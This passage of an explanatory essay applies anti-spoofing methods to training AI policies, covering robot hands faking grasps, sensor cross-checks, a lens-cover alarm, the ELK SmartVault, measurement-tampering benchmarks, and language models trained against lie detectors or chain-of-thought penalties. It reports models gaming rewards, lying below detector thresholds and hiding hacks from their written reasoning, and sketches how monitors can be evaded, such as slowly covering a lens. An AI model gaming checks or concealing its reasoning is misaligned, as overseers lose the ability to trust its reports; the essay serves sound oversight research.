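The prediction also served as the training reward, with 1 for a grasp that the network judged good and −1 for any other. After 50 rounds of 64 grasps, the robot's success rate had risen from 57 to 73 percent on familiar objects and from 49 to 63 percent on new ones. These figures count items that the robot extracted without removing anything else, so fooling the network could not have raised them. But each is based on only 120 picks, and Murray and colleagues did not report whether the network's errors became more common during training, as they did with the wrong drawer.

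This probe works even though it is completely predictable. Lifting and pulling an item is the first part of removing it from the bin, so a robot that learns to pass the test has learned most of the job. Randomness matters more when passing a test is easier than doing the task. For example, a robot that always faced a one-centimetre lift might learn a grip that holds for one centimetre and then slips. Randomizing the height of the lift would remove that advantage.

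The same test would have exposed the simulated hand of 2017. If a separate program had raised the hand after each attempt, the ball would have stayed on the table. The program has to be separate because a policy that controlled its own test could learn to keep the hand still, or to move it only along the camera's line of sight, where the gap between hand and ball is hardest to see.

### Moving the overseer's camera at random

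An overseer can also leave the robot alone and change the view. If the hand really holds the ball, the two stay together from every angle. If the hand hovers in front of the ball, a sideways step by the camera separates them. Let d be the distance from the camera to the ball, g the gap between the hand and the ball, and s the distance the camera moves. Measured at the ball, the hand then appears to shift by

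s × g / (d − g)

If the ball is a metre from the camera and the hand is 20 centimetres in front of the ball, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the hand by 2.5 centimetres relative to the ball, which a viewer could easily notice. If the gap is only 2 centimetres, the same movement shifts the hand by 2 millimetres, and the camera would have to move half a metre to shift it by 1 centimetre. Small random camera movements therefore reveal a hand held well in front of the ball, but a policy could still avoid detection by holding the hand closer.

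The timing of the camera's movement matters as much as its size. If the camera moves before the attempt and the policy can detect its new position, the policy can learn to hover the hand on the new line of sight. The overseer should choose the second view after the hand has stopped, when the policy can no longer change the result.

Checking only some attempts may be enough. In the invented example from the section on the hand, viewers rated a hover at 0.80 on average and an open grasp at 0.30. Suppose the overseer checks a random share q of attempts with a second view that always exposes a hover. The hover's average score is then 0.80 × (1 − q), which is less than 0.30 once q exceeds 62.5 percent. If the overseer also deducts a point whenever the second view shows that a hand that looked full is empty, the average becomes 0.80 − 1.80q, and checking 28 percent of attempts is enough. But the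 deduction also punishes honest attempts that fail out of sight, so it can cause overjustification, as a suspicious viewer can.

Random lighting could provide similar evidence. When a lamp moves to one side, a ball and a hand that aren't touching cast separate shadows. For the Camera Dropbox agents, which pushed a box in front of the camera, the overseer could put a small light beside the hole and make it blink at random. If the camera stopped recording the blinks, something would be blocking its view. An honest agent could also set off this check, as it could any check for a blocked view.

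A random view would help little with the wrong-drawer robot, because its judge misread accurate images. Re-rendering the scene did help, but that is possible only in a simulator.

The hand and the Camera Dropbox agents both trained with a fixed camera, so neither experiment shows how a policy would adapt to random views. A direct test would be to train one set of hands with a fixed camera and another with random views, then use the simulator's record of the ball to count how many apparent grasps were real. Adding a random lift to some runs would show whether the hands that appear to hold the ball from every camera angle are actually holding it.

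## Cross-checking several sensors when all of them may be fooled

An overseer can sometimes expose a false report without disturbing the scene by adding an instrument that measures something the original one missed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an early case in which a program was evolving circuits that were supposed to oscillate, or produce a steadily repeating signal. Some scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating properly. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

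### A radio that scored as an oscillator

Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many candidate designs, keeps the better ones and combines them to make the next batch. Each design was a setting of programmable switches that connected ten transistors on a circuit board. The goal was a signal that repeats 25,000 times a second, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Instruments took 20 readings of each circuit's output over two milliseconds, and the program calculated the score

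a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, and k is a constant. The second term is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first term rewards any strong output, including noise. Layzell added it because random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on.

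Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. The false oscillators had weak outputs whose frequency fluctuated rapidly on the oscilloscope, which plots a signal over time. According to Bird and Layzell, the radio signals these circuits picked up were steady enough to score well over the two-millisecond test. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, although nobody had meant them to be part of the circuit.

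The oscilloscope was useful partly because it did not affect the score, so evolution had not favoured circuits that looked right on it. But in earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged, because they used it as a path to ground. An extra sensor present throughout training can become one more thing to exploit, so an overseer may want to keep at least one sensor in reserve for occasional checks.

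### How many faulty sensors a majority can outvote

Sensors that measure the same quantity can continuously check each other. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) explains a standard way to do this. Each sensor has a known error bound ε, so if it reads y, the true value should lie between y − ε and y + ε. The reading is faulty if the true value lies outside that interval.

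If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, at least n − f of their intervals contain the true value. The controller finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals, and the smallest interval that covers all those points is the fusion interval. The true value must be inside it, so any sensor whose interval doesn't touch the fusion interval must be faulty.

In an invented example, a robot moves at 10 kilometres per hour and has three speed sensors, each of which reports an interval. The controller assumes that at most one sensor is faulty, so it looks for speeds that lie in at least two of the intervals.

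| Situation | Wheel sensor | Camera | GPS | Fusion interval | Sensor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 9.3–10.3 | 9.6–10.8 | 9.1–11.1 | 9.3–10.8 | None |
| GPS far off | 9.3–10.3 | 9.6–10.8 | 13.0–15.0 | 9.6–10.3 | GPS |
| GPS slightly off | 9.3–10.3 | 9.6–10.8 | 10.2–12.2 | 9.6–10.8 | None |
| Camera and GPS off together | 9.3–10.3 | 13.4–14.6 | 13.0–15.0 | 13.4–14.6 | Wheel sensor |

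When only the GPS is wrong, the fusion interval still contains the true speed, although a small error goes undetected. When two sensors are wrong in the same way, the controller accepts the false speed and rejects the only correct sensor.

The fusion interval is useful only if f is less than half of n, rounded up. The controller can therefore tolerate one faulty sensor out of three or four, and two out of five. If it allowed for two faulty sensors out of three, it would have to accept any point that lies in at least one of the intervals. In the second row, that would stretch the fusion interval from 9.3 to 15.

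Ordinary faults complicate this, since a GPS receiver also gives wrong readings in a tunnel. Park and colleagues give each sensor an allowance for faulty readings, such as one in any three. If two intervals don't overlap, at least one of the two sensors must be wrong. The program counts how often this happens for each pair and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the pair's combined allowance. With an allowance of one in three for each sensor, three disagreements in a row raise the alarm. If the allowances are correct, the method never raises a false alarm, but it misses any attack that stays within them.

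Park and colleagues also point out that using different kinds of sensor gives attackers more to choose from. A GPS signal is easy to fake, while a wheel sensor may be hard to reach.

### What three checks are worth

Suppose three detectors examine every attempt at a task, and each misses 5 percent of the fakes. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss the same fake with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. An overseer who rejects anything that any detector flags would then accept only one fake in 8,000. A majority vote would accept 0.73 percent of fakes, because a fake needs to get past only two detectors, but it would cause fewer false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine attempts, the stricter rule rejects about 3 percent of them and the vote about 0.03 percent.

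These figures collapse if some fakes fool all three detectors for the same reason. Let c be the share of fakes that do so. To keep each detector's total miss rate at 5 percent, let it miss each of the other fakes with probability p = (0.05 − c)/(1 − c). All three then miss a fake with probability

c + (1 − c) × p³

| Fakes with a shared cause (c) | All three detectors miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
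| 0% | 0.0125% | 0.73% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.80% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

If a shared weakness affects one fake in a hundred, 80 times as many fakes get past the strict rule as multiplying the detectors' miss rates would suggest. Testing the detectors separately wouldn't reveal the weakness, since each would still miss 5 percent of fakes.

Detectors may also tend to miss the same attacks because some types of fake are harder for all of them. Suppose two detectors each miss 6 percent of silicone masks and 59 percent of another type of attack, similar to the tenth-best results for those types in NIST's test. If attackers use both types equally often, each detector misses 32.5 percent of attacks overall, and multiplying the two overall rates gives an estimate of 10.6 percent for attacks that both miss. But even if the misses are unrelated within each type, both detectors miss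 17.6 percent of attacks. An attacker who uses only the harder type gets past both 35 percent of the time.

If a policy trains against three detectors, the share of fakes that fool all of them can grow, because training reinforces errors that earn reward. When each passed check adds some reward, the policy can learn to fool the detectors one at a time. The overseer can instead give a reward only for passing every check, so that the policy has to fool all the detectors at once before training reinforces the trick. This makes the trick harder to find, but many honest successes can then go unrewarded because of one unreliable sensor.

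### Depth, infrared and heat

To avoid shared weaknesses, developers of face recognition can combine cameras that rely on different physical properties. A depth camera measures the distance to each point, so it can tell a flat photograph from a face, however sharp the print is. A near-infrared camera lights the face with infrared. Phone screens produce visible light, so a face displayed on one largely disappears from the infrared image. A thermal camera records the heat that skin gives off, and a sheet of paper lacks a face's pattern of warmer and cooler areas.

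| Fake | Colour camera | Depth camera | Near-infrared camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | Can look right | Flat | Depends on ink and paper | Wrong heat pattern |
| Face on a screen | Can look right | Flat | Face mostly missing | Wrong heat pattern |
| Silicone mask on a person's head | Can look right | Right shape | May reflect light differently from skin | Cooler at first, then warms up |

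The extra cameras help much more against photographs and screens than against masks. A worn mask has roughly the right shape, and a thin one gradually takes on the wearer's warmth, so it can get past both the depth and thermal cameras.

The measurements also have to come from separate sources. The 2018 system that estimated depth and pulse from ordinary video used one camera for both, so a good enough recording could fool both estimates. The NetHack agent's success check had the same problem, because it relied on the display that the agent's hallucination had corrupted. An attacker with access to the computer could even inject matching data for all the cameras.

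Sensors of different kinds can share a weakness. Sound at a resonant frequency can disturb both accelerometers and gyroscopes, according to the survey of earlier attacks in *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's automated search, which exposes sensors to sound, laser light and electromagnetic waves, found 46 vulnerabilities in 13 sensors of nine types.

On a robot hand, a force sensor in the wrist would complement a camera well. A hand hovering in front of a ball may look on screen as if it is holding the ball, but the sensor would not register the ball's weight. To fool both sensors, the policy would have to do something else, such as hook a finger under something heavy, while still appearing to the camera to hold the ball.

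### An alarm for a covered camera

An overseer can also monitor the camera itself. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) built a surveillance-camera alarm for covered lenses and abrupt scene changes.

For every frame, the program calculates the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the fine texture, measured as the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It compares these with reference values averaged over recent clean frames (12 in the main test). A cover alarm requires the texture to fall below 45 percent of its reference value and the brightness to shift by more than 20 levels but no more than 45. A scene alarm requires the brightness to jump by more than 80 levels between frames. Other rules suppress alarms caused by events such as a switch to night mode.

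Frames that trigger an alarm never enter the reference. If they did, a cover that stayed in place would soon count as normal. Ma and colleagues confirmed this with a version that updated the reference from every frame. It stopped raising the alarm while the cover was still in place.

They tested the alarm on short videos with simulated interference, 80 for each condition:

| Condition | Videos with an alarm |
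|---|---|
| No change | 3.8% |
| Covered lens | 93.8% |
| Abrupt scene change | 48.8% |
| Change in room lighting | 10.0% |
| Moved or rotated camera | 3.8% |

The alarm went off no more often for moved cameras than for untouched ones. Ma and colleagues say it is not meant to detect moved cameras, because movement can leave the average brightness and texture of the image unchanged. A simpler method, which measures how much the pixels differ from a clean frame, caught 77 of the 80 moved cameras but gave false alarms on 31 percent of the unchanged videos.

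The alarm's limits are clearer on a public dataset of longer videos, which also cont
 artificial tampering. Only 22 of the dataset's 576 tampering events matched the kinds of interference the alarm was designed for. The alarm caught nine of those 22, but only 1.6 percent of the 382 events that were clearly outside its design. It raised no false alarms on nine hours of other footage without tampering. Ma and colleagues also trained a neural network on one of the dataset's two cameras. The network caught 89 percent of tampered frames from that camera, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. On the other camera, it couldn't catch any tampered frames without exceeding that rate.

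Covering the lens slowly would probably get past the alarm. Suppose the texture falls by 5 percent per frame and the brightness also changes slowly. Each frame then has about 70 percent of the average texture of the 12 frames before it, which is above the 45 percent threshold, so it counts as clean and is added to the reference. After 60 frames, or two seconds of ordinary video, less than 5 percent of the original texture is left. Keeping one fixed reference image would prevent this, but the alarm would then have to allow for daylight and other harmless changes.

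The hovering robot hand from 2017 wouldn't trigger this alarm. It hid the ball but left most of the picture intact, and a real grasp also looks like a robot hand in front of a ball.

### A diamond that every camera shows

Every check so far works only if a reading disagrees with another reading or with an expectation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what an overseer can do when there is no such disagreement. Their thought experiment involves the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond.

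An AI system controls the machinery. It includes a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given its view so far and a possible series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

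Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is a good idea to add independent sensors, such as extra cameras pointed at each other, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. A system capable of sufficiently sophisticated plans might fool all the sensors, and nobody can be sure in advance that it won't. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

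"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly predicts a picture of a diamond because someone will have tampered with the camera, it must have used information about the tampering. The paper proposes training a reporter, an extra part of the model, to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would give the same answers in those situations, so the answers can't show which one training has produced. A direct translator reports the diamond's location as the predictor represents it, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. When tampering fools people, only the direct translator gives the right answer. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator,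 because it reproduces them and so fits the data better.

This argument shows that training could produce the wrong reporter, not that it usually will. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for the worst case and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the same group, the Alignment Research Center, focuses on the narrower question of whether a model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault or only that it will appear to.

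### The vault as a computer program

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into an experiment. They define measurement tampering as interference with several measurements that makes a good outcome appear to have happened when it hasn't. Their vault is a Python list, and the diamond is an object in it. Code for a protector runs first, then code for a robber. Three measurements then check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

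| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Robber takes the diamond | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| Protector adds shiny glass, robber takes the glass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Protector adds a hard rock, robber takes the diamond | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
| The same, but the protector also rewrites the shine and description checks | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

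The last row is a fake positive, where every measurement passes but the diamond is gone. A real positive passes every measurement and still has the diamond. The task is to distinguish them without being told which is which during training.

Roger and colleagues divided the programs into two sets. The trusted set uses 29 simple templates for the protector's and robber's actions, none of which can make all the measurements pass once the diamond is gone. The untrusted set also uses 76 harder templates. The split imitates an AI system that first learns by copying people, who understand what it does, and then develops behaviour of its own that they can't follow.

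There were 5,000 trusted programs for training, half of which kept the diamond, and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 8,000 of the untrusted programs were real positives, 2,000 were fake positives, 7,000 failed every measurement and 3,000 had mixed results. The researchers knew which positives were fake, but the techniques received only the code, the measurements and the set each program came from.

### Four ways to find the fake positives

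All four techniques start from a language model trained to predict the measurements from the code. For the vault, the model had 350 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Three of the techniques then train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal representation of a program.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed attempts at tampering. If only one or two measurements pass, something has interfered with them. The probe learns to separate these mixed cases from the trusted programs, in the hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.

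Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones, using only programs that pass every measurement. Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set differ from the trusted programs, but the fake positives may differ more.

Probing after concept erasure first finds the average difference between the model's representations of untrusted programs that pass every measurement and of those that don't, then deletes that direction. A probe trained on the trusted set then can't simply use the predicted measurements, and may have to rely on information about the diamond.

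Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself. It still trains the model to predict each measurement using all the programs. But when it trains the model to predict whether all three measurements pass, it leaves out the untrusted programs where all three passed. The researchers hoped this overall prediction would then depend on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering.

The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones.

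| Technique | AUROC on the vault programs |
|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 |
| Probing after concept erasure | Above 0.89 on average, with large variations |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 |

All four techniques beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. To set a ceiling, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true answers, which the techniques did not receive. They conclude in one place that none of the techniques came close to this ceiling, and in another that all four did. The AUROCs in the table show that the techniques were useful but still made mistakes.

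An overseer also needs a threshold score to separate fakes from real positives. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives, and aimed to let 5 percent of fakes through. The actual share was 3.8 percent with the evidence probe and 3.5 percent with the dirtiness probe, so in this case the overseer could set a threshold without any labelled fakes.

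Exclusion fine-tuning scored well, but probably not because of the mechanism the researchers had in mind. When they left out the continued training on individual measurements for the untrusted positives, the AUROC was 0.90, about the same as with the full method.

### Stories, text and test cases

The same techniques did worse on three other datasets. In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions, and in some stories the AI forges the evidence. Probing for evidence of tampering did best but was still far below the ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly.

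Another dataset consists of instructions for editing a text. The classifier has to determine whether a particular condition in the instructions applies, but other conditions can produce the same edits. The evidence probe beat the baselines but again fell well short of the ceiling. In the last dataset, the classifier has to determine whether a piece of code is correct or merely passes its tests. This task is the closest to a problem programmers already face, and none of the techniques clearly beat the baselines on it.

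Mixed results may explain part of the difference. In the vault they are strong evidence of tampering, but code can also pass some tests and fail others because an honest programmer made a small mistake. A probe trained on such cases learns about ordinary errors rather than tampering.

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that asking a language model would solve at least some of their datasets, and GPT-4 provided the true answers for the stories this way. They expect this to fail when the model understands more about a situation than people do, because it has learned from human writing and may answer with what people would believe. The datasets are meant to stand in for such situations, so if a current model could read the vault programs and answer correctly, that would not show that asking works when a model understands more than people do.

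The researchers also wrote the tampering code themselves, so the experiments did not include a policy that learned to tamper or trained against the detectors. A real policy would probably leave less evidence, since training would discourage mixed results that earn less reward. The best technique would then have few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper in a safe environment.

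### Which tasks allow several measurements

These results are from 2023, and follow-up was slow at first. A later reviewer who had used the benchmarks was disappointed that the paper had only two citations and that nobody else seemed to have published work with the datasets. The reviewer planned to include some results in a forthcoming paper. One reader released a trained measurement predictor for the vault so that others could try new methods.

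The same reviewer raised a more basic objection. The approach needs redundant measurements that are reliable as long as nobody tampers with them. The reviewer argued that such measurements can't be built for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI systems to do.

As a partial answer, Roger and colleagues argue in the paper that for many tasks, an overseer can prevent most failures by measuring concrete, short-term outcomes. For example, an AI system that runs a power plant might hack the electricity meters or buy electricity elsewhere and resell it, but whether the plant generates power is a physical fact that several instruments can measure. They accept that research is harder, because if people can recognize a good solution only when it is complete, measuring the intermediate steps won't show whether a system is making progress or holding back.

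Another reader asked about effects outside the measured area, such as a system taking over the world to stop anyone from shutting down its power plant. One of the researchers replied that a gradual takeover should first have measurable effects on the small part of the world the system can influence. A system that escaped in a few actions would be a different problem, because measurements taken afterwards would come too late.

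## What anti-spoofing offers against a trained agent, and where the comparison fails

In each of the cases below, a fairly simple check would have exposed the false report.

| Case | Where the falsehood entered | A check that would have exposed it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand hovering in front of a ball | Scene: the camera angle | A second view, or a lift by a separate program | Another camera, or control of the arm after each attempt |
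| Camera Dropbox agent | Scene: a box in front of the camera | A light beside the hole that blinks at random | A light the agent can neither move nor predict |
| Evolved radio | Scene: signals from nearby computers | An oscilloscope | An instrument that has no effect on the score |
| Stamping Ant | Sensor: impacts beyond its range | Distance covered, divided by time | A position sensor that impacts don't disturb |
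| Assistant that discards error messages | Data: the log | A search for the package after installation | Access to the computer |
| Hallucinating NetHack agent | Display: one map for agent and check | The monster's true identity | The game's memory |
| Robot at the wrong drawer | Judge: the vision model | The position of the middle drawer | Simulator state, a sensor on the drawer or a person |

Most of these checks are easy to choose only in hindsight, and they come from a small part of anti-spoofing. Passive face detectors detect traces of a print or a screen, so on a physical robot they would not flag a hovering hand, since the hand and the ball would both be real. Signed images wouldn't help either, because the camera would be sending exactly what it recorded. Signatures and injection tests matter mainly for agents that can write files. Challenge-response and cross-checks carry over best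 to robots, along with the practice of reporting errors separately for each type of fake.

### An impostor and a policy in training

An impostor who holds up a mask has decided before the first attempt to fool the system. The impostor can study the detector, choose a type of fake and buy materials. But the system's owner can lock the account after a few failures, so the impostor can't rely on luck.

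A policy in training starts with no plan, but it gets thousands of attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand happens to produce a convincing fake. The chance of getting at least one is then 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5 percent, in five attempts, and 99.4 percent in the 5,040 attempts that Luo and colleagues used for the drawer task.

An impostor who gets in by luck still has to work out why the attempt succeeded, whereas training automatically makes a policy more likely to repeat behaviour similar to any fake that earned a reward. Many visual reward models also give graded scores, which provide much more information than whether a lock opens. If a hand moves slightly closer to the camera's line of sight and the score rises a little, training can reinforce that movement.

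A thief may also leave a bank alone because it prosecutes fraud, whereas a simple robot policy responds to a penalty only after incurring it, usually many times. The policy has no motive for the overseer to discover beforehand, so the overseer can only ask which behaviour the training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Language models are closer to impostors in these respects, since they have read about tests and cheating and can write out a plan to take a shortcut.

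An impostor can never become Alice, but a policy can often learn to do the task. This difference helps the overseer most. A bank has to catch nearly every fake, while an overseer can manage with a weaker detector if honest attempts earn more reward than faking does.

### What the overseer controls

An overseer usually controls the room, the lighting and the cameras, whereas a bank sees its customers through their own phones, in whatever light they have. Unlike a bank, the overseer can often reset the scene, repeat an attempt from the same starting position with one camera moved, and check whether it still looks like a success. In a simulator, the overseer can also read the true position of every object.

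The overseer can examine the policy itself, too. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Such a classifier is much less certain to work on a robot. A policy rewarded only for appearing to hold a ball may not need to distinguish that from actually holding it, so it may never represent the difference.

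False alarms are also easier to tolerate with a robot, because it can try again, whereas a bank's customer may give up after two rejections. But the robot never reports a false alarm, so the overseer may not notice that a check is rejecting good work.

### When faking pays

A calculation with invented values shows how good the detector has to be. Suppose an undetected fake earns 1, a detected one costs a penalty L, and the detector catches a share d of fakes. An honest attempt succeeds with probability q, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Faking then pays when

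(1 − d) − dL > q

which is the same as d < (1 − q)/(1 + L). The table gives the detection rate above which faking stops paying.

| Honest success rate (q) | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 49% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

A heavy penalty seems to make even a poor detector good enough. However, detectors also flag honest work. If the detector flags a share f of honest successes and the penalty applies to those too, the average reward for an honest attempt is

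q × (1 − f(1 + L))

The face-swap detector of Firc and colleagues rejected 11.1 percent of genuine sessions. With that false alarm rate and a penalty of 9, an honest success would earn 1 − 0.111 × 10, or −0.11, on average, so the policy would do best to attempt nothing.

The formula also treats the detection rate d as fixed, but d is an average over many kinds of fake. Training favours the kinds that the detector misses, and no penalty can discourage a kind that the detector never catches.

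Cundy and Gleave trained language models to answer questions about information in a prompt, and the models could either tell the truth or lie. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log records a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. A classifier that read the original model's internal activity flagged suspected lies. The simulated evaluators valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

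The average value of lying is therefore 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, which is higher than 1 only if d is below one third. A detector that caught half of all lies would have been enough if the detection rate had stayed fixed, but it didn't. The researchers trained some models with GRPO, which samples several answers from the current model and reinforces the better ones. When the detector caught less than about 75 percent of the lies in the original data, these models lied more than 85 percent of the time.

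In one case, the detector caught 57 percent of the original lies. After the model was trained against it, 93 percent of the model's answers were lies, and almost all of those lies scored below the alarm threshold. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms. When the model was trained against a detector that caught 95 percent of the original lies, only 8 percent of its answers were lies.

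The model also lied less when training limited its search for new answers. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought lying close to zero, even when the detector caught only about 70 percent of the original lies. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own, lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. When the penalty was very weak, the model ended up starting every answer with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest".

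The comparison with a robot is imperfect because the incentives differ. These models could always have told the truth, but they lied because the evaluators valued an undetected lie twice as highly as the truth. A robot normally earns no more for a fake than for a real success, so it has less incentive to fake as it gets better at the task. But training could also lead a robot to the fakes its detector misses, and the average detection rate would then be just as poor a guide.

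### Why the start of training is the dangerous time

The top row of the table describes a robot that has just begun to learn. At a 2 percent success rate, honest effort yields more reward than faking only if the detector catches more than 98 percent of fakes, or more than 49 percent if each caught fake carries a penalty of 1. Once the robot succeeds half the time, these thresholds fall to 50 and 25 percent. But it may never reach that rate, because a robot that has switched to faking no longer practises the task, so its honest success rate stays low and faking continues to yield more reward.

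It therefore makes sense to raise the policy's success rate, for example with demonstrations, before it encounters a reward it could fake. The drawer policy of Luo and colleagues had learned from demonstrations and started at 17.2 percent, so by the formula a detector without a penalty would need to catch about 83 percent of fakes instead of 98. The overseer can also use resource-intensive checks on every early attempt and on a smaller share of later ones.

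Later training can bring harder fakes, because an unskilled policy can find only the easy ones. Hovering in front of a ball takes little skill, but the NetHack agent had to survive for thousands of turns before its trick could work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports from informal experience that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up training. (CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) The detection rate can therefore fall even as the policy gets better at the real task, so a high success rate alone doesn't justify dropping the checks.

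### Training on a detector or auditing with it

An overseer can include a detector's verdict in the reward or hold the detector back to test finished policies. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) illustrates the choice with a developer who has many ideas for training an AI system, only 10 percent of which produce a good one. A test passes 90 percent of good systems and fails 90 percent of bad ones.

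Out of 100 systems, nine of the 10 good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones pass. If the developer discards every system that fails and tries new ideas until one passes, that system has a 50 percent chance of being good. Finding one that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

If the developer instead trains each system to pass the test, and a bad system needs only a slight change to pass, MacDermott expects the probability to remain at about 10 percent, because training would turn detectable faults into undetectable ones. This figure is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50 percent follows from the assumptions.

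The first result depends on at least some of the ideas working. A commenter on the post expects different ideas to succeed or fail together more often than the example assumes. If every policy trained with a front camera learns to hover, discarding them one at a time won't produce a real grasp. MacDermott also accepts that an audit achieves little when good systems are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of systems are good and good systems are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being good.

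*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends training on some detectors, as long as they are strong and varied and developers keep others for evaluation. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who points out that all training already optimizes some proxy for the desired behaviour. This is plainly true of robots, because the reward camera and its judge are themselves a detector of success, and an overseer who refused to train on any detector would have no reward to use.

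In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier on the simulator's task labels. A policy trained on the verifier's scores became more successful without opening the wrong drawer more often. They also tried Robometer's published training recipe, which ends an attempt as soon as the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. With that recipe, success rose by 5.7 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1. Wrong-drawer failures scored below average under the verifier and above average under the recipe. An overseer can measure that difference before training, so the choice of what to train on doesn't have to rest on a general rule.

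Keeping a detector out of the reward does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a language model against a monitor that sees only its outputs can still make the model's reasoning hide bad behaviour. One suggested cause is that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Similarly, a robot that learned to curl its fingers to hide an empty palm from the front camera might also hide it from the side camera. Weighing the object would be a safer check than adding another camera view.

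An audit can also lose value with repeated use. If designers change the reward each time a policy fails the same audit, they gradually select policies that pass it. MacDermott acknowledges this risk but argues that it is usually much smaller than the risk from training on the test directly. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the result and how much retraining will cost.

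### Google's penalty on written shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened when training penalized the evidence of shortcuts. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

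In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the increase in unmentioned hacks is larger than the change in percentages. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end, and those not mentioned in the written reasoning would rise from 11 to 46, so an overseer who relied on that reasoning would miss about four times as many.

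This was one small run, but others have found similar effects. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the concealment in openly available models rewarded both for the task and for passing a monitor. A model can also leave something unsaid for other reasons. In their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning an applicant's nationality. It still didn't mention it and continued to convey it through the tone of the summary, probably because it had tended to avoid the subject before training.

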